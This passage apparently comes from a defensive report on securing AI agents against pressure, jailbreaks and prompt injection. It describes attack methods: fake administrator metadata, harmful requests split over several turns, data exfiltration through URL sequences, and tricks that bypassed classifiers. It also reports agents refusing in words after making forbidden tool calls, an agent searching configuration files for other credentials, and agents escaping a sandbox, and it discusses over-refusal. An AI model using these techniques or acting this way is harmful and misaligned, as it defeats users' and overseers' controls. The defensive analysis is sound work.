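Repeated pressure has subtler effects than the airline cases suggest. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), GPT-4o made a correct clinical decision and then faced the same pressure for ten turns. Bare disagreement changed the decision most often, 22.7% of the time, but the model usually soon returned to its original answer. Pressing for one particular wrong answer changed fewer decisions, but those changes lasted and left final accuracy at 84.1%. The first change typically came between the fourth and sixth turns.

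Even a brief lapse matters for an agent because it can act before it recovers. For example, an agent that gives in to a request for a refund in round five has already paid it by the time it recovers in round six.

Claimed authority had little effect in the same experiment. When the person applying pressure claimed to be a physician or a senior physician, the model changed its decision less than 10% of the time, although professional status had mattered more in single messages. A claim may be more effective when convincing false evidence supports it. Wallace and colleagues tested their attacking model, GPT-Red, against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it sets prices and talks to customers over Slack. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 by sending a message with fake metadata that marked it as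 coming from a trusted administrator. GPT-Red also achieved its other two goals, one of which was to cancel another customer's order.

The agent could not tell from the text alone that the administrator was fake. Training can make a model more sceptical of messages that claim to come from an administrator, but some of those messages are real, and an agent that ignores them is useless to its owner.

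*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) groups urgency with authoritative, pleading or aggressive behaviour as forms of social pressure. None of them changes what the task formally requires. If a customer says that a child will go hungry without the refund, the 30-day limit still applies, but refusing seems more harmful, and a model trained to be helpful may give that harm too much weight. The same paper argues that pressures accumulate over a conversation, so testing them one at a time may overstate how well an agent resists them.

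### Agents asked to do plain harm

An agent should refuse to order a forged passport even if no shop policy forbids it. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) became a standard test for requests like this. It has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, from fraud to terrorism, each worded in four ways. The agent works with imitation tools with no real effects. The checks, mostly written by hand, give partial credit for steps such as calling the right tools in the right order, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that the agent finished half the tasks. Each harmful task also has a harmless version, which shows how well the agent would do if it weren't refusing.

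Among the 2024 models, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of direct harmful requests and scored 82.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%. When the team wrapped every request in the same ready-made jailbreak text, Claude's refusals fell to 16.7% and its score rose to 68.7%. On the tasks it no longer refused, Claude scored 81.9%, almost the same as on harmless ones, so the jailbreak had removed most of the refusals without making the agent less competent.

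In AgentHarm, the attacker makes the harmful request in a single message. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, used 44 of its tasks to test requests spread over several messages. One model invents a respectable persona and splits the harmful goal into stages, most of which look innocent alone. Another model plays the persona, and two judges report whether the agent refused and whether the stage is complete, so that the attacker can rephrase or move on. A comparable attack on the refund agent might start with a question about the order, then ask for a small correction to the recorded reason for return, and mention a refund only once the record supports one.

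The attacker could try ten plans of up to ten turns each. The table gives AgentHarm scores in English:

| Agent | Single message (%) | Request split over turns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 |

Part of the increase probably comes from extra tries, since the right-hand column shows the best score over all ten plans and the left-hand column shows the score for a single request. Extra tries can't be the whole explanation, though, because an older multi-turn method designed for chatbots had five plans and scored lower than the single message on every model. Gemini 3 Flash's increase is within the margin of error.

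Qwen3-Next scored 79.2% on the harmless twins, so by the end it was doing nearly everything it could. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 held up much better, which shows training can make a large difference. But progress hasn't been steady. On single messages, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16.0% is no improvement on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 13.5%, although the two teams' set-ups may not match exactly.

Neither the language used nor the amount of reasoning offers a simple explanation for these failures. Agents showed no consistent weakness in Urdu or Telugu, although chatbots often refuse less reliably in languages with little training text. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before acting lowered its scores, yet a medium amount of reasoning was slightly safer than a high one.

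### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A tester who reads only an agent's replies can miss that it did what it claimed to refuse. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tools for handling sensitive data in fields such as medicine and finance, then tried to talk them into misusing the tools. Every model sometimes refused in its reply after making the forbidden tool call. In one case, an agent wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it was querying and exporting clinical data.

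This happened 219 times, or in at most about one run in twenty, even with a prompt that told the models to check their authority before calling any tool. The scoring used the final reply, after all tool calls had ended, so some of these agents may have looked up the records, realised what they were reading and then declined to pass it on. A late refusal still offers some protection when the tool call was a lookup, but none when it was a payment.

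The prompt's wording strongly affected some models. The share of runs without a forbidden call changed by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive when the prompt urged free use of tools instead of caution. A buyer of a highly sensitive model depends heavily on whoever writes the prompt.

### Training against an attacker that learns

Refusal training and the hierarchy both need examples of attacks, and any fixed collection runs out. Wallace and colleagues warn that models quickly overfit to such collections, learning to resist only the patterns in them. Their alternative is adversarial training, in which the attacks change as the model improves. GPT-Red is an attacking model that OpenAI trained together with a group of defending models. One round works like this:

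1. The system picks a defender and an ordinary task, such as researching a question on the web, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking private data.
2. It chooses a place where a real outsider could plant text, typically one tool result. The attacker can't touch the user's own instructions or other privileged files.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the outcome and revises it, within a limited number of queries.
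4. The attacker submits a final version. The system checks that it obeys the restrictions, and an invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The defender meets the attack in the middle of its task and carries on.
6. The system scores both sides and adjusts both models.

For indirect injections, the attacker earns a reward by achieving the malicious goal with a valid attack. The defender has to ignore the planted instruction and also finish the user's task. If resisting were enough, the defender could get a perfect score by abandoning its task whenever it read outside text, and training would produce an agent that resisted injections but would not do ordinary tasks such as summarising a web page. In the jailbreak training the paper describes, however, the rubric measures only harm, so some other part of the training has to discourage blanket refusal.

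Training the attacker and defender together keeps the attacks difficult as the defender improves. In a smaller experiment on instruction conflicts, the attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to counter a strategy, then rose again when the attacker found a new one. Defenders trained this way improved faster and became more robust than those trained against an attacker that never changed. With only one defender, however, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow type of attack. Adding defenders with different strengths forced it to look for each one's weakness.

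OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as it had used for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. GPT-Red had a higher success rate against GPT-5.1 than the human participants' average on scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, as it had done with weaker predecessors since GPT-5.2.

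### How far GPT-5.6 improved

OpenAI made all of the following measurements itself, many of them with the same attacker that had supplied the training material.

To check for overfitting, the team trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and saved the stronger half for testing. They also kept some datasets out of training, along with every attack on coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these reserved sets. These results are the best evidence in the paper that training gives broad protection, since the model had not been trained on attacks on coding agents and nobody had written it a rule for them. On the hardest set, nearly half the attacks may still have worked, though Wallace and colleagues caution that grading errors keep any model from reaching 100%.

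GPT-Red's new attacks in the competition's scenarios succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts on average. Safeguards outside the model were turned off, so the complete product should resist attacks better. None of the human participants' saved attacks succeeded when replayed, after a person corrected one grading mistake. This second result is weaker evidence because it comes from a static test of attacks from 2025.

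The largest gain was against direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, so that it mistakes an outsider's plan for its own. GPT-5.1 withstood 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had already learned the instruction hierarchy, so ranking instructions by source evidently helps little when a model misidentifies the source. But these attacks came from an attacker that specialised in them, and GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same family of attackers. The improvement might be smaller against a different attacker.

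Anthropic cited a less favorable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 20.0% breach rate within 15 attempts. This is consistent with OpenAI's figure, because a success rate of only 1.5% per attempt would produce it if the attempts were independent. DeepMind's tests of Gemini 4 Argon showed that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

I don't see how more training of this kind could turn a low rate of successful attacks into a guarantee. It reduces the success of attacks that the attacker model finds, and GPT-Red's attacks on one model often failed on another, which suggests that each model has its own weaknesses. Successive rounds can find and repair many of these weaknesses without showing that none is left. Wallace and colleagues say robustness is far from solved and report that GPT-Red has had less training in image attacks, jailbreaks and attacks over several turns. The refund agent's customers mostly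 use the last two, so the evidence of improvement is weakest for their attacks.

### Refusing honest customers

Stronger training can also make a model refuse legitimate requests. An honest customer whose kettle broke on day 12 may be angry, repeat the demand five times and ask for the manager. If the model has learned to associate that behavior with fraud, it may turn down a refund that the shop's policy allows. Guo and colleagues report that their training caused little loss of ability and made GPT-5-Mini more helpful on general safety tests. The GPT-Red paper lists excessive refusal among its measures but gives no rate for it.

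A shop can add its own safety instructions to the prompt, but these can also make the model worse at harmless tasks. Talokar and colleagues found that a simple safety prompt lowered Qwen3-Next's scores on harmful multi-turn tasks by 37% on average over seven languages, and its scores on harmless tasks by about 6%. A 37% reduction in English would still leave a harmful score of roughly 41%. The effect of such a prompt depends on the model's training. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added a prompt encouraging refusals, GPT-4o's score under the jailbreak text fell from 72.7% to 9.5%, but Mistral Large 2's barely moved, from 80.5% to 79.5%. The jailbreak's designers hadn't adapted it to the new prompt, so GPT-4o's result may overstate how well the prompt protects it.

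A test can catch both kinds of error only if it includes customers whose requests should be granted. *TACT-Bench* (2026) starts from 17 adversarial tasks and adds 23 similar ones in which the agent should grant the request, with at least one for each adversarial task. A shop could build its own version by pairing the day-47 kettle with one that broke on day 29 and making both customers equally rude.

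## Filters that screen what goes in and out

A company that can't retrain its model can still add a classifier to screen inputs and outputs, and use its own software to handle whatever the classifier flags. It can change the classifier or that software without altering the model.

### Where a filter sits

The refund agent offers four positions for a classifier:

| Position | What the filter reads | What that text can't settle | Typical response to a flag |
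|---|---|---|---|
| User input | The customer's message | What the agent will do with it | Refuse the request |
| Retrieved material | The courier's note, sometimes with the user's task | Whether the note is true | Delete the suspicious part, or add a warning |
| Model output | The reply as the model writes it | What a coded reply means, unless the filter also reads the question | Stop the reply partway |
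| Proposed action | The request to refund £40 to a certain card | Whether the customer is owed £40 | Block it, or ask a person to confirm |

The harm a mistaken flag does depends on how the system responds to it. If the filter deletes one sentence from the courier's note, the agent can still finish the task, so a false alarm may do no harm. ChatGPT has a check for information that is about to go from a conversation to a third party. When the check flags something, OpenAI either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

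In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has filters at two of the four positions. By November 2026 this was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one filter that scans whatever the agent retrieves and attaches a warning to anything that looks like an injection, and another that checks risky actions before they run. When the second filter blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. Retries also give a hijacked agent more chances, so the software hands over to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

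### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the refund agent receives one million messages, of which 100 are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

- Attacks caught: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False alarms: 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 95 ÷ 5,095 ≈ 2%

The filter wrongly flags only one honest customer in 200, but about 98% of its flags are false because honest customers outnumber attackers 10,000 to one. On a test set in which half the messages were malicious, more than 99% of its flags would be correct. A shop can't use such a test to predict what share of its own flags will be correct unless it knows roughly how common attacks are.

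Most classifiers produce a score, and the shop sets the threshold for flagging a text. For half the flags to be correct while still catching 95 attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%, fifty times lower. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Changing the filter's design can involve the same trade-off. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) has one model argue that a text is an injection, another argue that it is harmless, and a third decide. When the models were copies of Google's Gemma 3, this cut false alarms on harmless prompts with suspicious-looking words to 26%, from 42% when a model was simply asked. However, the share of planted email attacks missed rose from 4% to 26%.

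The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If each attack would cost the shop £40, the filter saves it £3,800, which is a poor return for turning away 5,000 honest customers. The same filter might be worth using if one successful attack could empty the shop's bank account, or if a flag led only to an extra identity check.

Having a person check every flag would be slow, and people are bad at this kind of work. At two minutes each, 5,095 flags take 170 hours, and the reviewer sees about 53 false alarms for each attack. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved an agent's commands during a coding session. The organisers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after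 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a bank's fraud team would. But real users of Claude Code approve 97% of approval requests, so the habit isn't limited to the experiment.

A second classifier can screen the flags before a person reviews them. If it kept 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, the person would have about 340 cases to review, roughly a quarter of them attacks. The shop would miss about five more attacks. Auto mode's action filter shows the same tradeoff on real data. Its fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower second stage cut that to 0.4% but raised the share of unauthorised actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions.

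### Turning written rules into a filter

A classifier needs thousands of labelled examples, and real attacks are scarce for the same reason that most alarms are false. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, generated the examples from written rules. The Anthropic team wanted to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its main worry was the universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most questions in a field. The method goes like this:

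1. The team writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A model without safety training writes questions on every topic, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or wrap them in known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
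4. The team trains one classifier on the questions and another on the answers, mixing in ordinary harmless text so that they learn what to leave alone.

The answer classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of one), so it can cut off a reply partway through. When a new danger appears, the team can edit the rules and generate fresh examples.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. These figures come from automated attacks on chemical-weapons questions. The paper also reports that human attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, but they faced an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The two results therefore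 don't show that a filter with few refusals withstood 3,000 hours of human attack. Anthropic's later account mentions a bug bounty in which someone found a universal jailbreak.

The first design was vulnerable because one classifier read only questions and the other read only answers. Attackers scattered a forbidden question through computer code and had the model reassemble it, or told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore has one classifier read the answer together with the question. This takes more computation, so a classifier that needs less screens the traffic first. In the final version, this first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the protected model already computes as it writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

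| Design | Serious breaches found | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for both | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Cheap classifier, then a full one | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a full classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

A serious breach here means an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. The filters' cost has clearly fallen by a large amount, with the final version adding about 1% to the cost of running the model. How much the refusal rate fell depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but the new design's rate is only about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table's first row, which is for a rebuilt version of the old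 design.

The evidence on robustness is weaker than the number of attempts suggests, because one breach in 198,000 attempts and two in 226,000 could easily reflect the same underlying rate. Together, the three newer designs had eight breaches in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, so reading both sides of the conversation probably helps. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that outside experts found universal jailbreaks in the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools. They report none for the final design.

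### From dangerous answers to unauthorised actions

Sharma and colleagues report testing their classifiers only in a chatbot. Two features of dangerous knowledge make it easier to filter than an agent's actions.

Making a weapon takes many steps, and the attacker needs help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A fraudulent refund takes one step, so the same filter would let it through 60% of the time.

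Instructions for purifying a nerve agent are forbidden no matter who asks for them, but some actions are allowed only in certain circumstances. A £40 refund, for example, is proper on day 12 and improper on day 47, even though the request looks the same on both days. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests how guardrails handle this difficulty. Each of its 40 test scenarios has four versions, which keep the operation the same and change only the authorisation.

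The engineering does carry over, since auto mode's action filter also works from written rules and runs a check that uses little compute before one that uses more. It does well when a command is obviously dangerous, blocking 89% of those that Anthropic's paid testers mostly approved. It does worse at judging what the user has permitted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a code base) as consent for a command that overwrites the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 purpose-built prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions, partly because edits to files inside the project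 skip the classifier. The two figures are compatible because the 89% is for obvious danger and the 81% is for unclear permission. An agent with broad access will meet many cases of both.

A filter works better with more information. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A refund filter would likewise do better if it had the delivery date. Giving it the whole order record would be unwise, though, because the courier's note could then mislead the filter as well as the agent. Anthropic withholds all retrieved text from its action filter for this reason. It also withholds the agent's own explanations, which might lead the filter to approve a bad action. The shop could pass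 on only the delivery date, from a database field that the courier can't edit.

### Commands and claims in planted text

Filters on retrieved material work well when an attack looks like a command. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has an ordinary language model check a text for injected instructions and copy out any it finds. Software then deletes the matching words. With GPT-4.1 as the filter, this method wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean material on AgentDojo and missed 0.13% of the attacks, and no attack succeeded. Older detectors did much worse. DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms but missed nearly half the attacks, while a small classifier from ProtectAI missed 22% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean material.

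The attacks behind these figures came from four fixed templates, with phrases such as "ignore the previous instructions". Shi and colleagues report that PromptArmor also withstands adaptive attacks. An independent team should check that, because PIGuard blocked every attack until Ma and colleagues' attacker adapted, and then it let 28% through.

Planted text doesn't need to contain a command. The courier's note might read: "Parcel crushed in transit. Depot manager has approved a full refund." The agent should take this into account if it is true, but a fraudster could write the same words, and a filter that has only the note can't tell the difference. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and concludes that designers must also limit the damage a successful attack can do. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian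 (2026) tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard on emails with plausible claims of authority, and both versions did little better than guessing. The shop can ask the depot, but then the protection comes from the depot's answer rather than the filter.

### When two filters miss the same attack

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks, and the shop blocks anything that either one flags. The chance that an attack gets past both is:

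P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the errors are unrelated, 10% × 10% = 1% of attacks get past both filters. If the second filter is a copy of the first, 10% get past, and the shop has paid for a second filter that adds no protection. A vendor's test measures the second filter's miss rate on all attacks, but the shop needs the rate for attacks that the first filter let through. Attackers raise that rate when they search for wording that gets past every filter at once. False alarms, however, add up fastest when the filters differ. If two filters each wrongly flag a different 0.5% of honest customers, together they would stop about 10,000 people in the earlier example.

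Anthropic's experiment with the paid testers provides a rough check of how this works when the second filter is a person. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands the classifier blocked. Commands that fooled the classifier evidently tended to fool people too, so adding a tester as backup would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943.

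Filters complement each other better when they work from different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more jailbreaks than combining two classifiers. The test used a fixed set of about 7,000 saved conversations, so an attacker who set out to fool both the probe and the classifier might reduce that advantage.

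Auto mode follows the same principle. A successful injection has to get past the filter on retrieved text and then steer the agent into an action approved by a second filter, which never receives the injected text. The design is sound, but its most favorable test result is weak evidence that the filters work. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded with the filters off, so the filters had almost nothing to stop. The attacks were also tuned to an older model rather than to the filters.

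Separate filters can still miss the same attack. For example, a user might tell an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, where someone has changed the account number. The first filter checks the file and finds an ordinary bill with no commands in it. The second compares the proposed payment with the user's request and finds that they match. Neither has the supplier's real account number, and a third language model given the same material wouldn't have it either. A payment system that sends money only to suppliers on an approved list would stop the transfer without judging the text.

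## Limits on what an agent is permitted to do

A payment system that rejects refunds above £50 checks only the amount in the model's request, not the customer's message or the courier's note. An attacker who has completely deceived the model can make it request £300 repeatedly, and the system will refuse every time. Training and filters make harmful requests less likely, and a limit in ordinary software restricts what those that still occur can do.

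Web developers once had a similar problem. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and the database ran them because the site's command and the visitor's input arrived as one piece of text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, a paper by the security company LaunchSafe, recounts that the problem was solved by setting the structure of the command before adding the visitor's text, so that the database processed the text only as data. Better detection of malicious input had not solved it. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so the paper argues that the separation has to happen outside the model.

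### What a cap guarantees

Suppose the shop's software pays at most £50 per refund and at most 20 refunds a day, and holds any further requests until a person has reviewed them. The most the shop can lose on unreviewed refunds is then:

20 × £50 = £1,000 a day

The shop can calculate its maximum daily loss without knowing the attack success rate, which is hard to measure. Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 attempts in a day. With only the £50 cap on each refund, the shop could lose up to £2,500 if 0.5% of attempts succeed and up to £42,500 if 8.5% do. Adding the £1,000 daily cap limits the loss to £1,000 in both cases.

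An agent's payments need both a cap on each payment and a cap on the total. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes tests in which an attack that split a payment into small pieces always succeeded when the system had no cap on the total, and never succeeded when it had one.

A daily loss of £1,000 still adds up to £365,000 a year if nobody checks the refunds afterwards, so the shop has reason to want a low attack success rate too. An attacker could also use up the day's 20 refunds early in the day and leave honest customers waiting. If the shop normally owes 60 refunds a day, someone must review the other 40, or the shop must raise the cap and accept a larger possible loss. The cap covers only refunds, so if the agent can also issue vouchers or change prices, each of those powers needs its own limit.

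A limit stops only the actions it covers. A 1972 US Air Force study, which the LaunchSafe paper takes as a model, set three conditions for this kind of check: every access must go through it, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to verify. Agents can break the first condition even when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic describes one that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. If the refund agent could find the finance team's credentials that way, the cap on its own account would protect very little.

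### Less access, isolation and undoing

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its current task needs. The maintenance agent in the six agencies' scenario needed permission to install a patch, but it could also delete the firewall logs, and the insider exploited that.

The refund agent needs to look up one customer's order and return money to the card that paid for it. The shop could therefore build a refund tool that accepts an order number and an amount, and let the payment system fill in the card. The tool has no field for a different card number, so an instruction in a courier's note to refund another card can't succeed through that tool, even if the model tries to follow it. The software can also block refunds larger than the customer's payment and repeat refunds for the same order. None of this stops a customer who lies about a broken kettle, because that customer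 wants the money on the original card.

Sandboxing puts the agent in an isolated environment with few outside connections. A coding agent in a sandbox might be able to change files in one folder but have no internet access. OpenAI says ChatGPT runs the small applications it builds in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks the user for consent. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but notes that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. A sandbox, like a cap, also has to work as its builders intended. The Hugging Face break-in began with agents escaping a test environment.

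A third approach is to make mistakes easy to undo. Claude Code's auto mode skips its classifier for edits inside a project partly because version control keeps the old versions for a person to review. A shop could hold each refund for a day before sending the money, and an email agent could archive messages instead of deleting them. The Meta researcher who lost an inbox could then have recovered it. Undoing a mistake only helps if someone notices it in time, and it can't recall leaked information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, suggests reserving stronger warnings and extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

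### Sources, sinks and links

OpenAI borrows source-sink analysis from older security engineering to decide where limits are most useful. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page the agent reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. The courier's note is a source for the refund agent, and the refund tool is a sink. An attack needs both, and the shop can't stop reading notes, so it limits the refund tool.

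OpenAI applied this reasoning to web links. When software opens a link, the website receives the full URL, which can contain data. A planted instruction might tell the agent to load an image from an attacker's site and add the user's email address to the end of the URL. The attacker then reads the email address in the site's logs, and the user may see nothing unusual. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites isn't enough, because many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere and a link to a trusted site can lead to the attacker's. A strict list also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

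OpenAI's Safe Url check tests whether the exact address was already public, because an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain a secret from it. A separate program with no access to anyone's conversations records addresses on the open web. If the agent's link matches one of those records, ChatGPT loads it. Otherwise, ChatGPT holds the link back or warns the user first.

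OpenAI aims to guarantee only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. It makes clear that the page behind the link may still be false or contain an injection. An attacker might also get around the check by publishing ten pages numbered 0 to 9, waiting for the index to record them, and persuading the agent to open them in the order of the user's PIN. Each address would be public, but the sequence would reveal the PIN. The check as OpenAI describes it wouldn't obviously catch this, although the model might refuse or another safeguard might block the attack.

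### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control extends source-sink analysis to everything the agent handles. Software labels each piece of data with its origin, carries the labels along as the agent combines the data, and checks them before each action. Two well-known systems that work this way are CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), and FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025).

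Imagine that a shop employee, whom the shop trusts, tells the agent to refund an order and send the warehouse a summary of the courier's note. FIDES would handle the request roughly like this:

1. The planning model reads the employee's request, which has a trusted label, and asks for the order record.
2. The software labels each field of the record. The price comes from the shop's own database and counts as trusted, while the courier's note counts as untrusted.
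3. The planner gets the price, but the software stores the note under a name such as "note 1". The planner can refer to note 1 without reading it.
4. The planner requests the refund. The software checks the labels, finds that only trusted material led to this request, and pays.
5. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise note 1. The summary goes into storage with an untrusted label.
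6. The planner requests a message to the warehouse containing the summary. The software checks that no untrusted text influenced the choice of recipient, and that the recipients may read everything the message draws on.

An instruction hidden in the note can ruin the summary but can't redirect the refund, because the model that generated the refund request never received the note. Willison proposed this division between a planner and a quarantined reader in 2023.

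Labels also protect secrets. If Ann, Ben and Carol may read one document, and Ben, Carol and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both. FIDES computes this list of readers and blocks any message that would send the summary to anyone else.

CaMeL follows the same principle with a different design. It turns the user's trusted request into a program, then runs it in an interpreter that tracks where each value came from and who may read it. Outside text can supply values to the program but can't add steps.

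Some requests can't be fully planned in advance. If the employee says "refund the order if the note reports damage", the planner needs information from the note. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, a single bit, which is too little to carry a card number or a new instruction. But a dishonest courier can still turn a "no" into a "yes", which is enough to trigger an improper £40 refund.

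### Security and utility on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent without label checks, 152 injections succeeded, and none succeeded once the checks were on. Against FIDES with its checks off, 21 succeeded, because the planner could still open the stored text and act on it. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner therefore stopped most of the attacks, and the checks stopped the rest.

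Two of the team's choices make the zero look better than the result might be in a real office. First, AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the team removed them after inspecting them by hand, because in such cases the policy had blocked the action, the policy had permitted it, or the attack had only altered some text. That is reasonable, but it means the zero counts only attacks that break the policy. The second choice, which matters more, was to mark a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company setting up its own labels has no list of future attacks to work from.

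The checks also cost a lot of utility. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of tasks completed with no attack under way. The last shows the percentage of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on | Steps depend on content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
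| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than an ordinary agent with the same checks. But average task completion falls from about 84% for an agent with no checks to 50% for FIDES. The second comparison would matter more to a shop deciding whether to use protection.

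The losses have different causes in banking and travel. In banking, the agent can decide the steps in advance for about 56% of tasks. FIDES completed 52.5%, close to the most the policy allows, so a better model would add little. Many of the remaining tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent. In travel, the steps can be decided in advance for 90% of tasks, but FIDES completed only 41%, mainly because GPT-4o handled the stored text poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68%.

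CaMeL's results depend on the model too. The LaunchSafe paper reports that with o3, another OpenAI reasoning model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks and used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent, which completed 84%. CaMeL did far worse in Ma and colleagues' test with the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. The task sets differed, but a weak model probably struggles to write a correct program before it has read the relevant material.

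### What the guarantee covers

The mathematical guarantee for FIDES, called explicit secrecy, is that for any fixed sequence of tool calls, changing the secret data changes nothing that an outsider can observe directly. The agent therefore never copies a secret into a place where the policy forbids it, but it may still reveal something through its choice of actions. An agent that alerts an outside courier only when an order is worth more than £1,000 tells the courier something about the price without sending it. The PIN in the numbered pages would leak in a similar way.

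Costa and colleagues did not aim for a guarantee against these indirect leaks because they judged it too restrictive. Once the agent had read anything secret, the software would have to block nearly every call with publicly visible effects. CaMeL is also vulnerable to indirect leaks. Its designers demonstrated two, one of which worked by making the program hit an error under conditions the attacker chose.

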